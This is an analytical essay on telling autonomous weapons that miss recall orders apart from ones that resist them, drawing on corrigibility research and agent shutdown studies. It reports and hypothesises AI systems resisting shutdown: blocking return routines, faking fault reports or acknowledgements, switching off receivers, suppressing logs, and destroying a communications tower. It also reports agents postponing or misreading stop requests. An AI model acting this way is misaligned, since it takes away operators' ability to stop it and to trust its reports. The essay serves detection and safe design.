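# Autonomous weapons that miss a recall order and autonomous weapons that resist one

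## How a deployed weapon receives orders, and two ways it can fail to stop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The people who launch one may need to change its orders while it is in the field, for example because civilians have moved into the area or the war has ended. An *update* is any message that changes, suspends or cancels an earlier order. A *recall order* is an update that tells the weapon to stop its mission and return, stand down or disarm. A weapon may carry on after a recall order because it never received the order, or because it received the order and resisted it.

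Suppose an artillery unit launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The unit authorizes it to strike air-defence radars inside a marked area for six hours. In hour two the governments sign a ceasefire, and the unit sends a recall order. In one version, an enemy jammer that is still running keeps the signal from reaching the munition, which continues searching and destroys a radar in hour four. In the other, the munition's software receives the order and decodes it correctly. The munition then blocks the routine that would have turned it for home, reports a steering fault to the operator, and destroys the same radar in hour four.

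An observer on the ground would see no difference between the two flights. The jammed munition shows *uninformed persistence*: it continues because no update arrived, and it would have obeyed one that did. The other munition shows *active resistance*, which means acting to prevent, evade or undo an update that the system has detected or expects. (Some cases fall between the two, such as an order that arrives and that the software discards as a forgery; the next section sorts them.)

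The hardware in the example is ordinary. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes loitering munitions as a hybrid of guided missile and armed drone. The American Switchblade can circle for ten minutes and the Israeli Harpy NG for nine hours, well over the six hours in the example. Most of the models surveyed flew under remote control, but four in service, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets with no human involvement after launch. That count is now nine years old. When operating without human involvement, the munition flies to its area by satellite navigation or a stored route, switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions, ranks what it finds by rules loaded before launch, and turns to secondary targets if the preferred ones are missing.

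### The command link and how it breaks

A command link is the radio or satellite connection between a weapon and its operators. It carries orders to the weapon and sends back video, position and status reports. To recall the weapon, the operator's equipment encodes and transmits an order. The weapon's receiver picks it up, and the software checks that the sender is authorized, then interprets the order. Finally, a *stop mechanism*, the hardware or software that carries out a halt, has to act.

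A munition in flight can be halted in several ways. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that where a human supervises the attack, the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, and can then order the munition to destroy itself, resume circling or, with some models, fly back to base. Simply ceasing to steer an aircraft would be a poor way to stop it. Critch and Krueger (2020) make this point about AI systems in general in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they write that a safe shutdown usually means handing control to someone or something else.

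*Link loss* is a break in the connection caused by jamming, distance, terrain or a fault. A direct radio link needs a fairly clear line between the two antennas, so hills can block it, and at longer distances so does the curve of the earth. If the operator's antenna is ten metres up and the munition is flying at a hundred metres, contact ends at a little over 50 kilometres. A satellite relay extends the range but needs more equipment and adds some delay.

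Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that a receiver uses, and the jammer is often closer to the receiver than the operator is. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance, so a jammer five kilometres from the munition needs only about a hundredth of the power of an operator fifty kilometres away to put an equally strong signal into a simple antenna. Because jamming acts on receivers, a link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer close to the munition may block the operator's orders without blocking the video that the munition sends back.

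The munition's software may well detect that the link is lost, but it cannot detect whether anyone has since tried to send an order, or determine what the order was. The loss of the link therefore gives the software no way to distinguish ordinary fighting from a ceasefire.

An aircraft's designers decide in advance what it will do if it loses its link. *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) describes how the American Predator and Reaper drones fly in circles or return to base until the connection comes back. These drones need direct human input to fire, so they cannot attack while the link is down. The munition in the ceasefire case could still strike without a link, because it is already authorized to.

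### Authority given in advance

That permission, given in advance, is called *pre-delegated authority*. It lets the weapon take certain actions without further approval, including after link loss, and normally comes with limits. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that humans set the loitering time, the area and the category of target before launch. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires American weapons of this kind to complete engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to break off or obtain further input from the operator.

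Such a rule is hard to apply in the ceasefire case. At hour four, the jammed munition is attacking a permitted type of target within the area and six-hour limit that the unit loaded at launch. The unit's intention has changed since then, but the munition has a record only of the original one.

Militaries accept this risk partly because there may be no time to ask a human before responding to an incoming missile. Boulanin and Verbruggen also list reach, persistence and less dependence on constant contact with operators among the benefits that planners expect. Staffing is another reason. Scherer points out that flying a remotely piloted drone is so stressful and labour-intensive that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep pilots. The reason most relevant to recall is that militaries expect jamming, and an enemy with a transmitter can defeat a weapon that abandons its mission whenever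 its link fails. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

Pre-delegated authority is most useful in the same conditions in which a recall order is least likely to get through. This has evidently troubled some officers. Several loitering munitions designed for fully autonomous attack never got past development in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

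Official American thinking has since moved towards delegating more to AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised that April without announcing the change. The military expects to use systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and according to the doctrine, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The 2023 directive may be out of date by now, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on weapon autonomy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report.

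### From remote piloting to full autonomy

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For recall, the most useful breakdown is Scherer's, which separates three ways humans govern a weapon. *Direction* is setting the terms of its operation, from the original programming to the order for a particular attack. *Monitoring* is watching what it does. *Control* is the ability to intervene in real time, including by shutting it down. The six-hour authority in the example is direction, and the recall order is an attempt at control.

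The Department of Defense's categories fit along this range. Remotely piloted aircraft are at one end, because people direct, monitor and control them throughout. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and home in on targets by itself, but an operator chooses the individual targets or the specific group of targets. A type of target, such as a model of tank, is too broad to count as a specific group. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets once activated. Some autonomous weapons are classed as operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that a human can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department's directive bans no type of autonomous weapon outright, as the War on the Rocks commentary stresses, though senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before fielding.

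These categories describe how a weapon works as designed, with its link intact. Under heavy jamming, a munition classed as operator-supervised has no effective supervisor. The Department of Defense partly addressed this problem in the 2012 edition of the directive, since replaced. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, not select targets that an authorised human had not already selected. The rule did not cover what should happen if an operator had approved a target before the link was lost and now wanted to spare it.

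Some weapons cannot receive orders after launch. Scherer observes that humans direct such a weapon only through its initial programming. The question of missing or resisting a recall does not apply to it. The munition in the ceasefire case, by contrast, has a receiver and a stop mechanism, and both work at launch.

### Scripted controllers and agents that plan

Whether a weapon could actively resist a recall order depends mainly on how its software decides what to do, which is a separate matter from how much the weapon does alone.

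A *scripted* controller follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. One rule might make the munition climb, turn to its stored home position and disarm when it receives a valid recall order. Another might keep it in its search pattern when the signal drops. Such software can fail to stop because the order did not arrive, because the code contains an error, or because somebody wrote a rule without thinking through its consequences. It cannot work out a new way round a recall. The autonomous munitions that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, which have stored routes and pre-programmed target priorities, appear to be scripted, and the jammed version of the ceasefire case requires nothing more advanced.

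A *learned* system gets its behaviour from training. Engineers supply examples or a score to maximise, and an algorithm adjusts the software until it does well. To resist a recall order, a munition also needs a controller that *plans*, meaning one that predicts the results of different courses of action and picks the one with the best expected score. A learned image recogniser that feeds a scripted controller may make a dangerous error, such as mistaking a bus for a missile launcher, but it cannot resist an order because it only labels pictures.

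A made-up example shows how a recall order then becomes an obstacle. Suppose the score is one point for each radar destroyed, and the planner estimates a 60 per cent chance of destroying one radar in the time left. Staying is worth 0.6 points and flying home is worth nothing. When the recall order arrives, the planner estimates a 90 per cent chance that it could block the return routine. Blocking is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54 points, and complying is worth zero. Unless the score also rewards compliance or penalises interference, the planner will block the routine, even without hostility or a wish to survive.

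AI safety researchers make a general form of this argument. A system is usually more likely to meet its long-term objective if it stays in operation and keeps that objective, so, as *Human Control* (2023) puts it, some systems may have an incentive to do both. A system with this incentive will not necessarily resist a recall order. To resist, its planner has to represent the order as something that will change its own future, and it needs an available action that would interfere with the order. If a munition's stop mechanism is on a separate circuit that the planner cannot influence, the planner might calculate that resistance is worthwhile but be unable to resist.

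### Corrigibility, and why the difference matters

The resisting munition lacks *corrigibility*. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by its authorised operators and does not undermine their ability to correct it. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, presented it as a new problem area in *New paper* (2014). The paper itself, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), applies the word to a system that goes along with whatever its makers see as a correction, despite the default incentives just described. Later wordings are similar. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a system that remains open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* calls for agents with no incentive to manipulate,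 resist or deceive their operators, which would rule out both the munition's false report of a steering fault and its refusal to turn back.

Critch and Krueger compare an incorrigible AI system to an employee who ignores all criticism. The employer's last safeguard against such an employee is the power to dismiss them, but one who is crafty enough can defeat even a sound dismissal procedure through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. Critch and Krueger also treat corrigibility and the design of shutdown procedures as separate lines of research.

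The study of link loss comes from radio engineering and military command, where officers have long had to decide what a unit out of contact may do. The Department of Defense lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of weapon failure, alongside human error and faulty code. Specialists in this tradition ask whether the message got through, and tend to assume that a working weapon will act on it. Corrigibility researchers mostly start from a message that has arrived, or that the system can anticipate, and ask what the system will do about it.

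The jammed munition is corrigible throughout its flight. It would have turned back at the first intelligible order, and it destroys the radar because its information is two hours old. The resisting munition has accurate information, including news of the ceasefire, but resists the recall order. Greater planning skill cannot recover a message lost to jamming, but it can help a resisting munition find more ways around an order it has received.

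For the same reason, one repair will rarely fix both failures. A receiver that could not be jammed would have brought the first munition home in hour two, but it would not have helped with the second, which had already received the order. Changing the second munition's objective so that it no longer gained by staying in the air would not have brought back the first, which would have kept circling over its target area with four hours of authority left.

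## How to tell a missed order from a resisted one

A recall order works only if seven steps succeed. Someone must send it. The weapon must receive it, verify that it is genuine, interpret it correctly and rank it above any conflicting instruction. The weapon must still be physically able to obey, and then it must obey. If any step fails, the munition from the ceasefire case stays over its target area, and the operator may be unable to tell which step failed.

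### The steps of an order and the failure at each

Sometimes headquarters decides to recall a munition, but the unit fails to transmit the order or sends it to the wrong aircraft. As with jamming, the munition receives no message. Both are cases of a missing update, and a munition that carries on in either case shows uninformed persistence.

An order that reaches the receiver still has to pass *authentication*, the check that it comes from someone entitled to send it. Typically the sender runs the message and a secret key through a formula that yields a short code, and attaches the code to the message. The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. A counter or time stamp keeps an enemy from reusing a recorded recall. If the unit changed its keys after launch, noise altered part of the message, or the munition's clock has drifted, the check will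 fail and the software will discard a genuine order, which is called a *rejected update*.

Rejecting a recall message can also be the right response. If the software obeyed any message in the correct format, an enemy could send every munition home by *spoofing*, which means sending false signals that a system takes for genuine. Some AI agents have this weakness. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had copied the owner's display name, and the agent made no further check. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) planted stop requests in files and query results that AI agents read while working on computing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of the 32 planted requests and Qwen 3.8 27B on none. But Qwen was also the least obedient of the seven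 models when the request was genuine and the agents could not check the sender. On the same set of tasks, it failed to stop in 47.5 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for Gemini.

A munition can still misread a genuine message. Suppose the recall orders all munitions in sector 4 to stand down, but the munition carries a map from before the unit redrew its sectors. Scripted software will treat the order as meant for others. Software that interprets ordinary language can also mistake the purpose of an order. Biyani and colleagues told agents that they had used 95 per cent of their text budget and must terminate immediately. One model, Kimi K3, treated the order to stop as a deadline, replying, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A munition that misread a message that the mission ends at 14:00 in the same way would hurry to strike before then.

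A system receives and understands an *outranked update* but follows an instruction or rule that it ranks higher. The munition's engineers might have programmed it to attack any radar that is guiding missiles at friendly aircraft, even if the launching unit recalls it. They may have had good reasons for this rule, but it would still make the munition attack such a radar after the ceasefire. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was authentic and then postponed the shutdown, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

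By the next step, it may be too late to obey a recall order. Suppose the munition is diving at 100 metres a second and needs 200 metres to pull out. If the order arrives a second and a half before impact, the munition is 150 metres from the radar, and no software could pull it out in time. Perez remarks that a train resists stopping only through momentum, and that no rule can shorten the time its brakes need. A broken stop mechanism would also prevent the munition from obeying, at any height. Even a munition that obeys may not undo what it did earlier. If it has already passed the radar's position to a second munition, turning for home will not call off the second one. Perez makes this point about AI agents, which can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent.

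The remaining case is a munition that received, verified and understood the order, had no higher instruction, and could have turned, but blocked its return routine. This is active resistance at the last step, but a system that can plan could also resist at any earlier step. It could switch off its receiver, corrupt its stored key so that genuine orders fail the check, or begin its dive early so that a recall comes too late. Each would look like one of the innocent failures, so finding the step that failed does not show whether the system caused the failure.

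### The arrival test and the interference test

Two tests help distinguish a missed order from a resisted one. The *arrival test* is whether the weapon would have turned back if the order had reached its receiver intact. The *interference test* is whether the weapon responds to an order, or to the prospect of one, by doing something that makes the order less effective.

*Human Control* contains a formal relative of the arrival test. It defines a system as obedient if

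P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Here H is the human's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. S is the state of the system, and S = 0 means it has shut down. do(H = 0) means the analyst sets the request by hand instead of waiting for a human to make it. So an obedient system always shuts down when a human asks.

Read literally, the formula would count the jammed munition as disobedient, because the unit asked it to stop and it flew on. For a weapon with an unreliable link, the analyst has to intervene at a later step, when the order reaches the receiver. Let R = 1 mean that the order is in the receiver intact. If the jammer lets through one order in ten, the munition's probability of stopping is only 0.1 when the analyst sets H, but 1 when the analyst sets R. The difference is due entirely to the link.

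Engineers can find the fault by correcting one step at a time in a simulator that runs the munition's own software. They first place the recall order in the receiver and see whether the munition comes home. If it does not, they also mark the order as authenticated, then supply the correct interpretation, and so on through the later steps. The correction that brings the munition home shows which step failed.

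Biyani and colleagues use a similar method for AI agents. They replay a recorded task up to a chosen point, insert a stop request, and offer the agent a tool that checks the request's signature. If the tool confirms the request and the agent still does not stop, the failure cannot be due to a missing or forged order. In tests built from real conversations between software developers and an AI system, failures to stop made up 1.4 per cent of all responses, and 60.8 per cent of those failures followed such a confirmation.

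A system that ignores an order fails the arrival test without meeting the interference test. Suppose a programmer forgot to write code for handling recall messages. The order arrives, the software does nothing with it, and the munition flies the same path it would have flown if no order had been sent. Since nothing the munition does depends on the order, none of its actions can be a reaction against it. Rejected, misunderstood and outranked updates usually belong in the same group, because the munition carries on after the order arrives but does nothing to weaken the order.

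*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) says that a policy, meaning a system's rule for choosing actions, *responds* to a variable if some change to the variable would change the decision in at least one situation. The munition with the missing code does not respond to recall orders. A munition that blocks its return routine when a recall arrives does respond to them, even though it disobeys. An investigator who compares flights with and without the order must therefore look at what changed as well as whether anything changed.

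Comparing those two flights would also fail to detect a munition that disables its return routine in the first hour, before anyone has sent a recall order, because it would fly the same path with or without the order. The engineers have to vary the likelihood of a recall to detect this. They can tell the planner in simulation that no recall is possible on this mission and check whether it still disables the routine.

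Everitt and colleagues formalise part of the interference test as well. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a means by which its decision affects its score. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

E[U with X as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U].

U is the total score, X is the variable, and E is the expected value given what the system observes. On the left, the decision d affects the score only through X, and everything else stays as it would be under the policy. In a causal diagram of the situation, the incentive can arise only where a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score.

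In the ceasefire case, X is whether the return routine runs. The incentive exists because the planner's decision affects whether the routine runs, which in turn affects whether the munition stays to destroy a radar. If the routine runs on a separate circuit that the planner cannot influence, the incentive disappears. The definition also excludes side effects that contribute nothing to the score. Because it describes what an optimal planner would gain, it cannot by itself establish what a particular munition did.

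Corrigibility researchers make a similar distinction. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) summarizes their requirements, which include carrying out a correction when someone presses the switch and, separately, not trying to prevent the press.

The answers to the two tests can combine in four ways, and all four are possible for a munition.

| Case | Would it turn back if the order reached its receiver? | Does it act to weaken the order? |
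|---|---|---|
| Missing update | Yes | No |
| Rejected, misunderstood or outranked update | No | No |
| Order too late to obey | No, though it would have earlier | No |
| Avoided update | Possibly yes | Yes |
| Order received and then blocked | No | Yes |

### Avoided orders and false acknowledgements

An *avoided update* is one the system never received because it acted to avoid receiving it. This is a form of active resistance, even if the system would obey any order it did receive.

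Suppose the engineers make it impossible for the munition to disobey an order once it has decoded one, but let the planner control the radio. As in the earlier example, staying on station is worth 0.6 points and flying home is worth nothing. The planner estimates a 30 per cent chance of a recall. Leaving the radio on is then worth 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42 points, and switching it off is worth the full 0.6, so the planner switches it off. It gains by doing so only because the munition must obey any recall it decodes. If the munition could ignore a recall, the planner would gain nothing by switching off the radio.

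*Human Control* describes a related case, in which a chatbot is trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot may shape the conversation in ways that influence whether the user ever tells it to stop, so the interference comes before anyone sends the order. The obedience formula would not detect this, because the analyst sets the user's request by hand. *Human Control* therefore adds a condition that the user must still ask for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse.

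It can be hard to tell avoidance from bad luck. A munition that drops behind a ridge loses its direct radio link, but it may have dropped to hide from radar. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to distinguish the two. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have started the fire even if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

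To test the munition, the engineers would simulate the flight with the high route out of contact too. If the munition stays high, it had been flying low to lose the link. If it still drops behind the ridge, it was using the ridge for something else. The engineers would need further runs to detect a mixed motive, which Ward and colleagues extend their definition to cover.

A false acknowledgement, in which the munition replies that it is returning to base but flies on, raises a similar problem. If the planner sent the reply so that the unit would stop repeating the order, or would not warn people near the radar, this is active resistance. But an acknowledgement is good evidence only about the step that produced it. A radio can be set to acknowledge a message automatically on arrival, before any other software has read it, and a tired operator may take "received" to mean "obeyed".

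*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to run a health check on a server, and a halt order arrived after each agent's first or second command. The experimenters recorded separately whether the agent issued any further commands and whether its final message mentioned the halt. An agent can mention the halt and still keep issuing commands, or stop without mentioning it.

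Biyani and colleagues found a mixed case of this kind in tests built from developers' conversations. In 18.5 per cent of the failures to stop that they could classify, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the option that postponed the shutdown. The agent may have been deceptive or may have picked the wrong option by mistake, and the response alone is not enough to tell which.

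### The designer's part, and whether resistance needs intention

Some weapons are designed to stop receiving messages. Suppose engineers program a munition to switch off its receiver two kilometres from the target, so that an enemy cannot turn it back at the last moment with a forged recall. After that point it will miss genuine recalls too. The munition itself does not meet the interference test, because it still switches off its receiver at two kilometres when the engineers tell it in simulation that nobody will ever send a message. The engineers, however, wrote the rule only because messages might be sent, so any resistance is theirs.

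Perez makes the same point about Volkswagen's diesel cars. Managers and engineers, not the cars, were behind the scheme to cheat on emissions tests with software. An investigator who finds such a rule in a munition should ask who approved it and whether they understood that it would also block genuine orders.

Learned controllers make responsibility less clear. Suppose engineers reward a munition in training only for destroying radars, and it then tends to switch off its receiver near targets, though no one wrote that rule. If it still does this in simulations where recall is impossible, the behaviour is a habit left over from training. If it stops, the munition is resisting by the interference test, even though its engineers never meant it to.

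Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible system must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers, which suggests that resistance requires intention. *Human Control* argues for a definition based on behaviour and its consequences, because an examiner can test it without having access to the system's internals or assuming that the system maximises anything.

Ward and colleagues take a middle position by defining intention in terms of behaviour. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off before it has finished. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on anyway, it could leave the resistance out of its plan, so by their definition it resists intentionally. The definition does not require the robot to be conscious or hostile.

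Ward and colleagues also apply their definition of intent to real systems. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. But the method can give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then declined the same request when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. GPT-4 more probably declined because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. An experimenter who tries to fix one fact often changes others. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that their behavioural definition may count a very broad range of systems as having intent.

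Telling a missed recall order from a resisted one requires only a modest notion of intention. Under the interference test, a weapon resists if it interferes with a recall order because the order was sent or seemed likely. Without the word "because", the test would also count it as resistance when a munition drops behind a ridge for cover and loses the signal. Engineers can check the cause by varying the order, or how likely one is, and seeing whether the weapon's behavior changes, without deciding whether software has a mind.

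Asking a system why it didn't stop is a poor way to tell whether it missed the order or resisted it. Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI model to label the explanations that agents gave for not stopping. On one benchmark, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of these responses, yet few of those agents had used the signature check that would have shown whether it was genuine. On another, agents gave no justification in 52.1 per cent of responses. Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels do not establish the agents' motives.

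### Diagnosing a single flight

After an unanswered recall, an investigator may have only one flight to explain and no simulator, and then has to weigh the possible causes against the evidence. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that, before anyone looks at the records, there is a 90 per cent chance that the order never arrived, an 8 per cent chance that the software rejected it, and a 2 per cent chance that the munition is resisting it. The investigator then finds a receipt, an entry showing that the munition accepted a recall message. If the order never arrived, the chance of finding a receipt is 1 per cent, since it would take a fault such as a misfiled earlier message. The chance is 2 per cent if the software rejected the order and 90 per cent if the munition is resisting it.

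Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that cause, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

| Cause | Before the receipt | Probability of the receipt | Product | After the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 31% |
| Rejected | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 6% |
| Resisting | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 63% |

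One log entry recording receipt of the order has raised the probability of resistance from 2 per cent to 63 per cent. There is still a 37 per cent chance that the weapon missed the order and a fault logged it as received. Missed orders are so much more common than resisted ones that even a rare fault produces a good share of these entries.

The result also depends on which causes the investigator considers. A munition with a broken stop mechanism would also accept the order and carry on. Suppose the investigator gives that cause a starting probability of 2 per cent, taken from the 90, and the same 0.9 chance of producing a receipt. Resistance and mechanical failure are then equally likely, at about 39 per cent each. To tell them apart, the investigator needs records from later steps, such as the commands sent to the steering or any attempt to alter the return routine. For a scripted munition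 that cannot plan, the starting probability of resistance should be close to zero, and the same receipt would point to a fault in the code, the hardware or the log.

### Receipts and independent logs

Suppose instead that the investigator finds no receipt. If the receipts come from hardware that the planner cannot affect, the probability of finding none is 0.99 for a missing order, 0.98 for a rejected one and 0.1 for a resisted one. The absence of a receipt is then strong evidence against resistance, lowering its probability from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

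If the planner controls the receipts, and a resisting planner would suppress them 95 per cent of the time, a missing receipt lowers the probability of resistance only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. The missing receipt is then only weak evidence that the munition missed the order, because a resisting munition would probably have left no receipt either.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most AI agents write to a simple log file, which malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. It recommends restricting who can write to the log and using storage that either accepts only additions or reveals tampering. Perez says the ability to corrupt the evidence for a stop is one of the features that distinguish AI agents from older machines such as trains and escalators.

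In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting or editing an old entry breaks the chain. But the chain stays intact if the planner never records the recall. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, from its completeness, meaning that it contains every event. Signatures and fingerprints protect only integrity. To test completeness, an auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write.

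Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has none on file for it. If the server's records for that period are complete, they contradict the firm's claim. If the server had lost its records for that hour, the auditor could reach no verdict on that email. Likewise, a missing receipt in a munition's log is informative only if the investigator can show that the log was running and complete when the unit sent the order.

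In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service that receives an agent's action should sign the receipt with its own key and publish it, encrypted, to a public log, so that neither the agent nor the company running it controls the record. With a recall order, however, the receiver is the munition under suspicion, so some other component or another platform has to serve as the independent witness.

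Evidence could come from a radio unit, separate from the planner, that signs and stores every message before passing it on, from a relay aircraft that records what it retransmitted, or from a second munition listening on the same channel. Suppose the second munition received the recall and went home. Say the probability of this was 0.1 if the first munition's order was missing, since a jammer would probably have blocked both, and 0.9 if the first munition rejected or resisted the order. Starting again from the original probabilities, the probability of a missing order falls from 90 per cent to 50, while rejection rises to 40 and resistance to 10. Most of the increase goes to rejection, which points to a problem with authentication, so the investigator should check the keys before suspecting the planner.

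A separate radio unit can also help to distinguish an avoided order from a missed one if it writes a log entry every few seconds, whether or not a message arrives. Jamming would then appear in the log as a period of high noise, and a switched-off receiver would appear as a gap. A power fault would leave a gap too, so the unit would also need to record any command to shut it down.

The log must also survive the flight, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it hits its target, so the radio unit would have to transmit its signed entries before impact. This may be possible even under jamming, which can stop the weapon from receiving messages without stopping it from sending them.

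## Where military and AI safety texts treat the two as one problem

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working from a draft known as the rolling text, which stresses human control. In a white paper responding to the draft, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) object that the rolling text neglects what they call the "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown or override because it perceives the attempt as interference with its mission. They cite Soares and colleagues' paper on corrigibility in support, but their own example does not fit this definition.

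### A recall that loses to a standing order

In the example, commanders try to recall a unit after a situation calms down. The system treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs" and ignores it, which may restart the fighting.

This is an outranked update, because the system interpreted the recall correctly but gave its standing objective higher priority. It did not disable a stop mechanism, mislead its commanders or do anything else to weaken the recall. A scripted controller with a short priority list would behave the same way, and its priorities would come from whoever wrote "at all costs" without making an exception for recalls.

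A diplomat who mistook the example for resistance might call for research into why AI systems avoid shutdown, when engineers could fix this fault by moving recall orders to the top of the list. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. After fixing the list, the engineers might believe they had solved the stop button problem, even though a munition capable of planning could still switch off its radio before a recall arrived.

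Colijn and Podar do give an example of active resistance, but they file it under "deceptive alignment", their term for a system that appears to share its makers' goals only while supervised. A surveillance system identifies enemy positions accurately in testing, but in the field it starts reporting nonexistent enemies to avoid being shut down for underperforming. This meets the interference test because the system acts to prevent a shutdown it expects. A better stop button would not help, since the false reports give the operators no reason to press it.

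The white paper's summary table lists nine risks but does not include a broken command link, the most obvious reason an operator may be unable to intervene. Colijn and Podar conclude that regulators should concentrate on the classification algorithm, the software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. That would not help with recall, because both munitions in the ceasefire case classified the radar correctly.

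### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what he called a simulated test to a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the Society's account of the talk. In that account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. It earned points for destroying sites, so each no-go denied it points, and it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to hold it back.

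Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied the story, saying that the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's comments "were meant to be anecdotal", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The Society posted a notice on 2 June, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023).

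The War Zone pointed out that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base, and it had received no answer from his test wing. But Hamilton himself withdrew the claim, so the story isn't evidence of what any drone has done. He maintained that no experiment was needed to see that the outcome was plausible, which makes the story an argument about incentives.

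The argument depends on what the drone may do when it receives no signal. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator would forbid strikes on three of them. With the operator in contact, the drone scores seven. Cutting contact raises its score to ten if it may fire unless someone says no, but lowers it to zero if it may fire only after someone says go. Under the second rule, the drone has reason to protect both the operator and the tower. A "final go/no-go" sounds like the second rule, but the story makes sense only under the first. The War Zone raised a related difficulty, asking whether a drone that needed human approval to strike had somehow been free to rewrite its own parameters.

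Under the first arrangement, the weapon would shift from attacking the operator to attacking the tower because that scores higher. Killing the operator gains three points but carries a five-point penalty, while destroying the tower gains three points with no penalty.

The tower matters more for recall than the "killer" drone in the headlines at the time, because the drone resists the operator's orders by destroying the tower that transmits them. The orders then really do fail to arrive. The drone's log would contain no veto, and investigators in a war would probably blame the enemy for the wrecked tower. If they classified failures only by whether the message arrived, they would group this one with jamming, even though the drone had acted to avoid the veto, and recommend a second tower. The drone would have the same reason to destroy that one.

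### "Loss of control" as an umbrella term

Defence writers often describe what can go wrong with an autonomous weapon as a loss of control. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) defines a failure as "a loss of effective control", which means that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends.

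In the ceasefire case, the unit's intention changes in hour two, so the jammed munition is out of control from then on, although the munition itself hasn't changed. The definition also covers the resisting munition and one with a broken stop mechanism.

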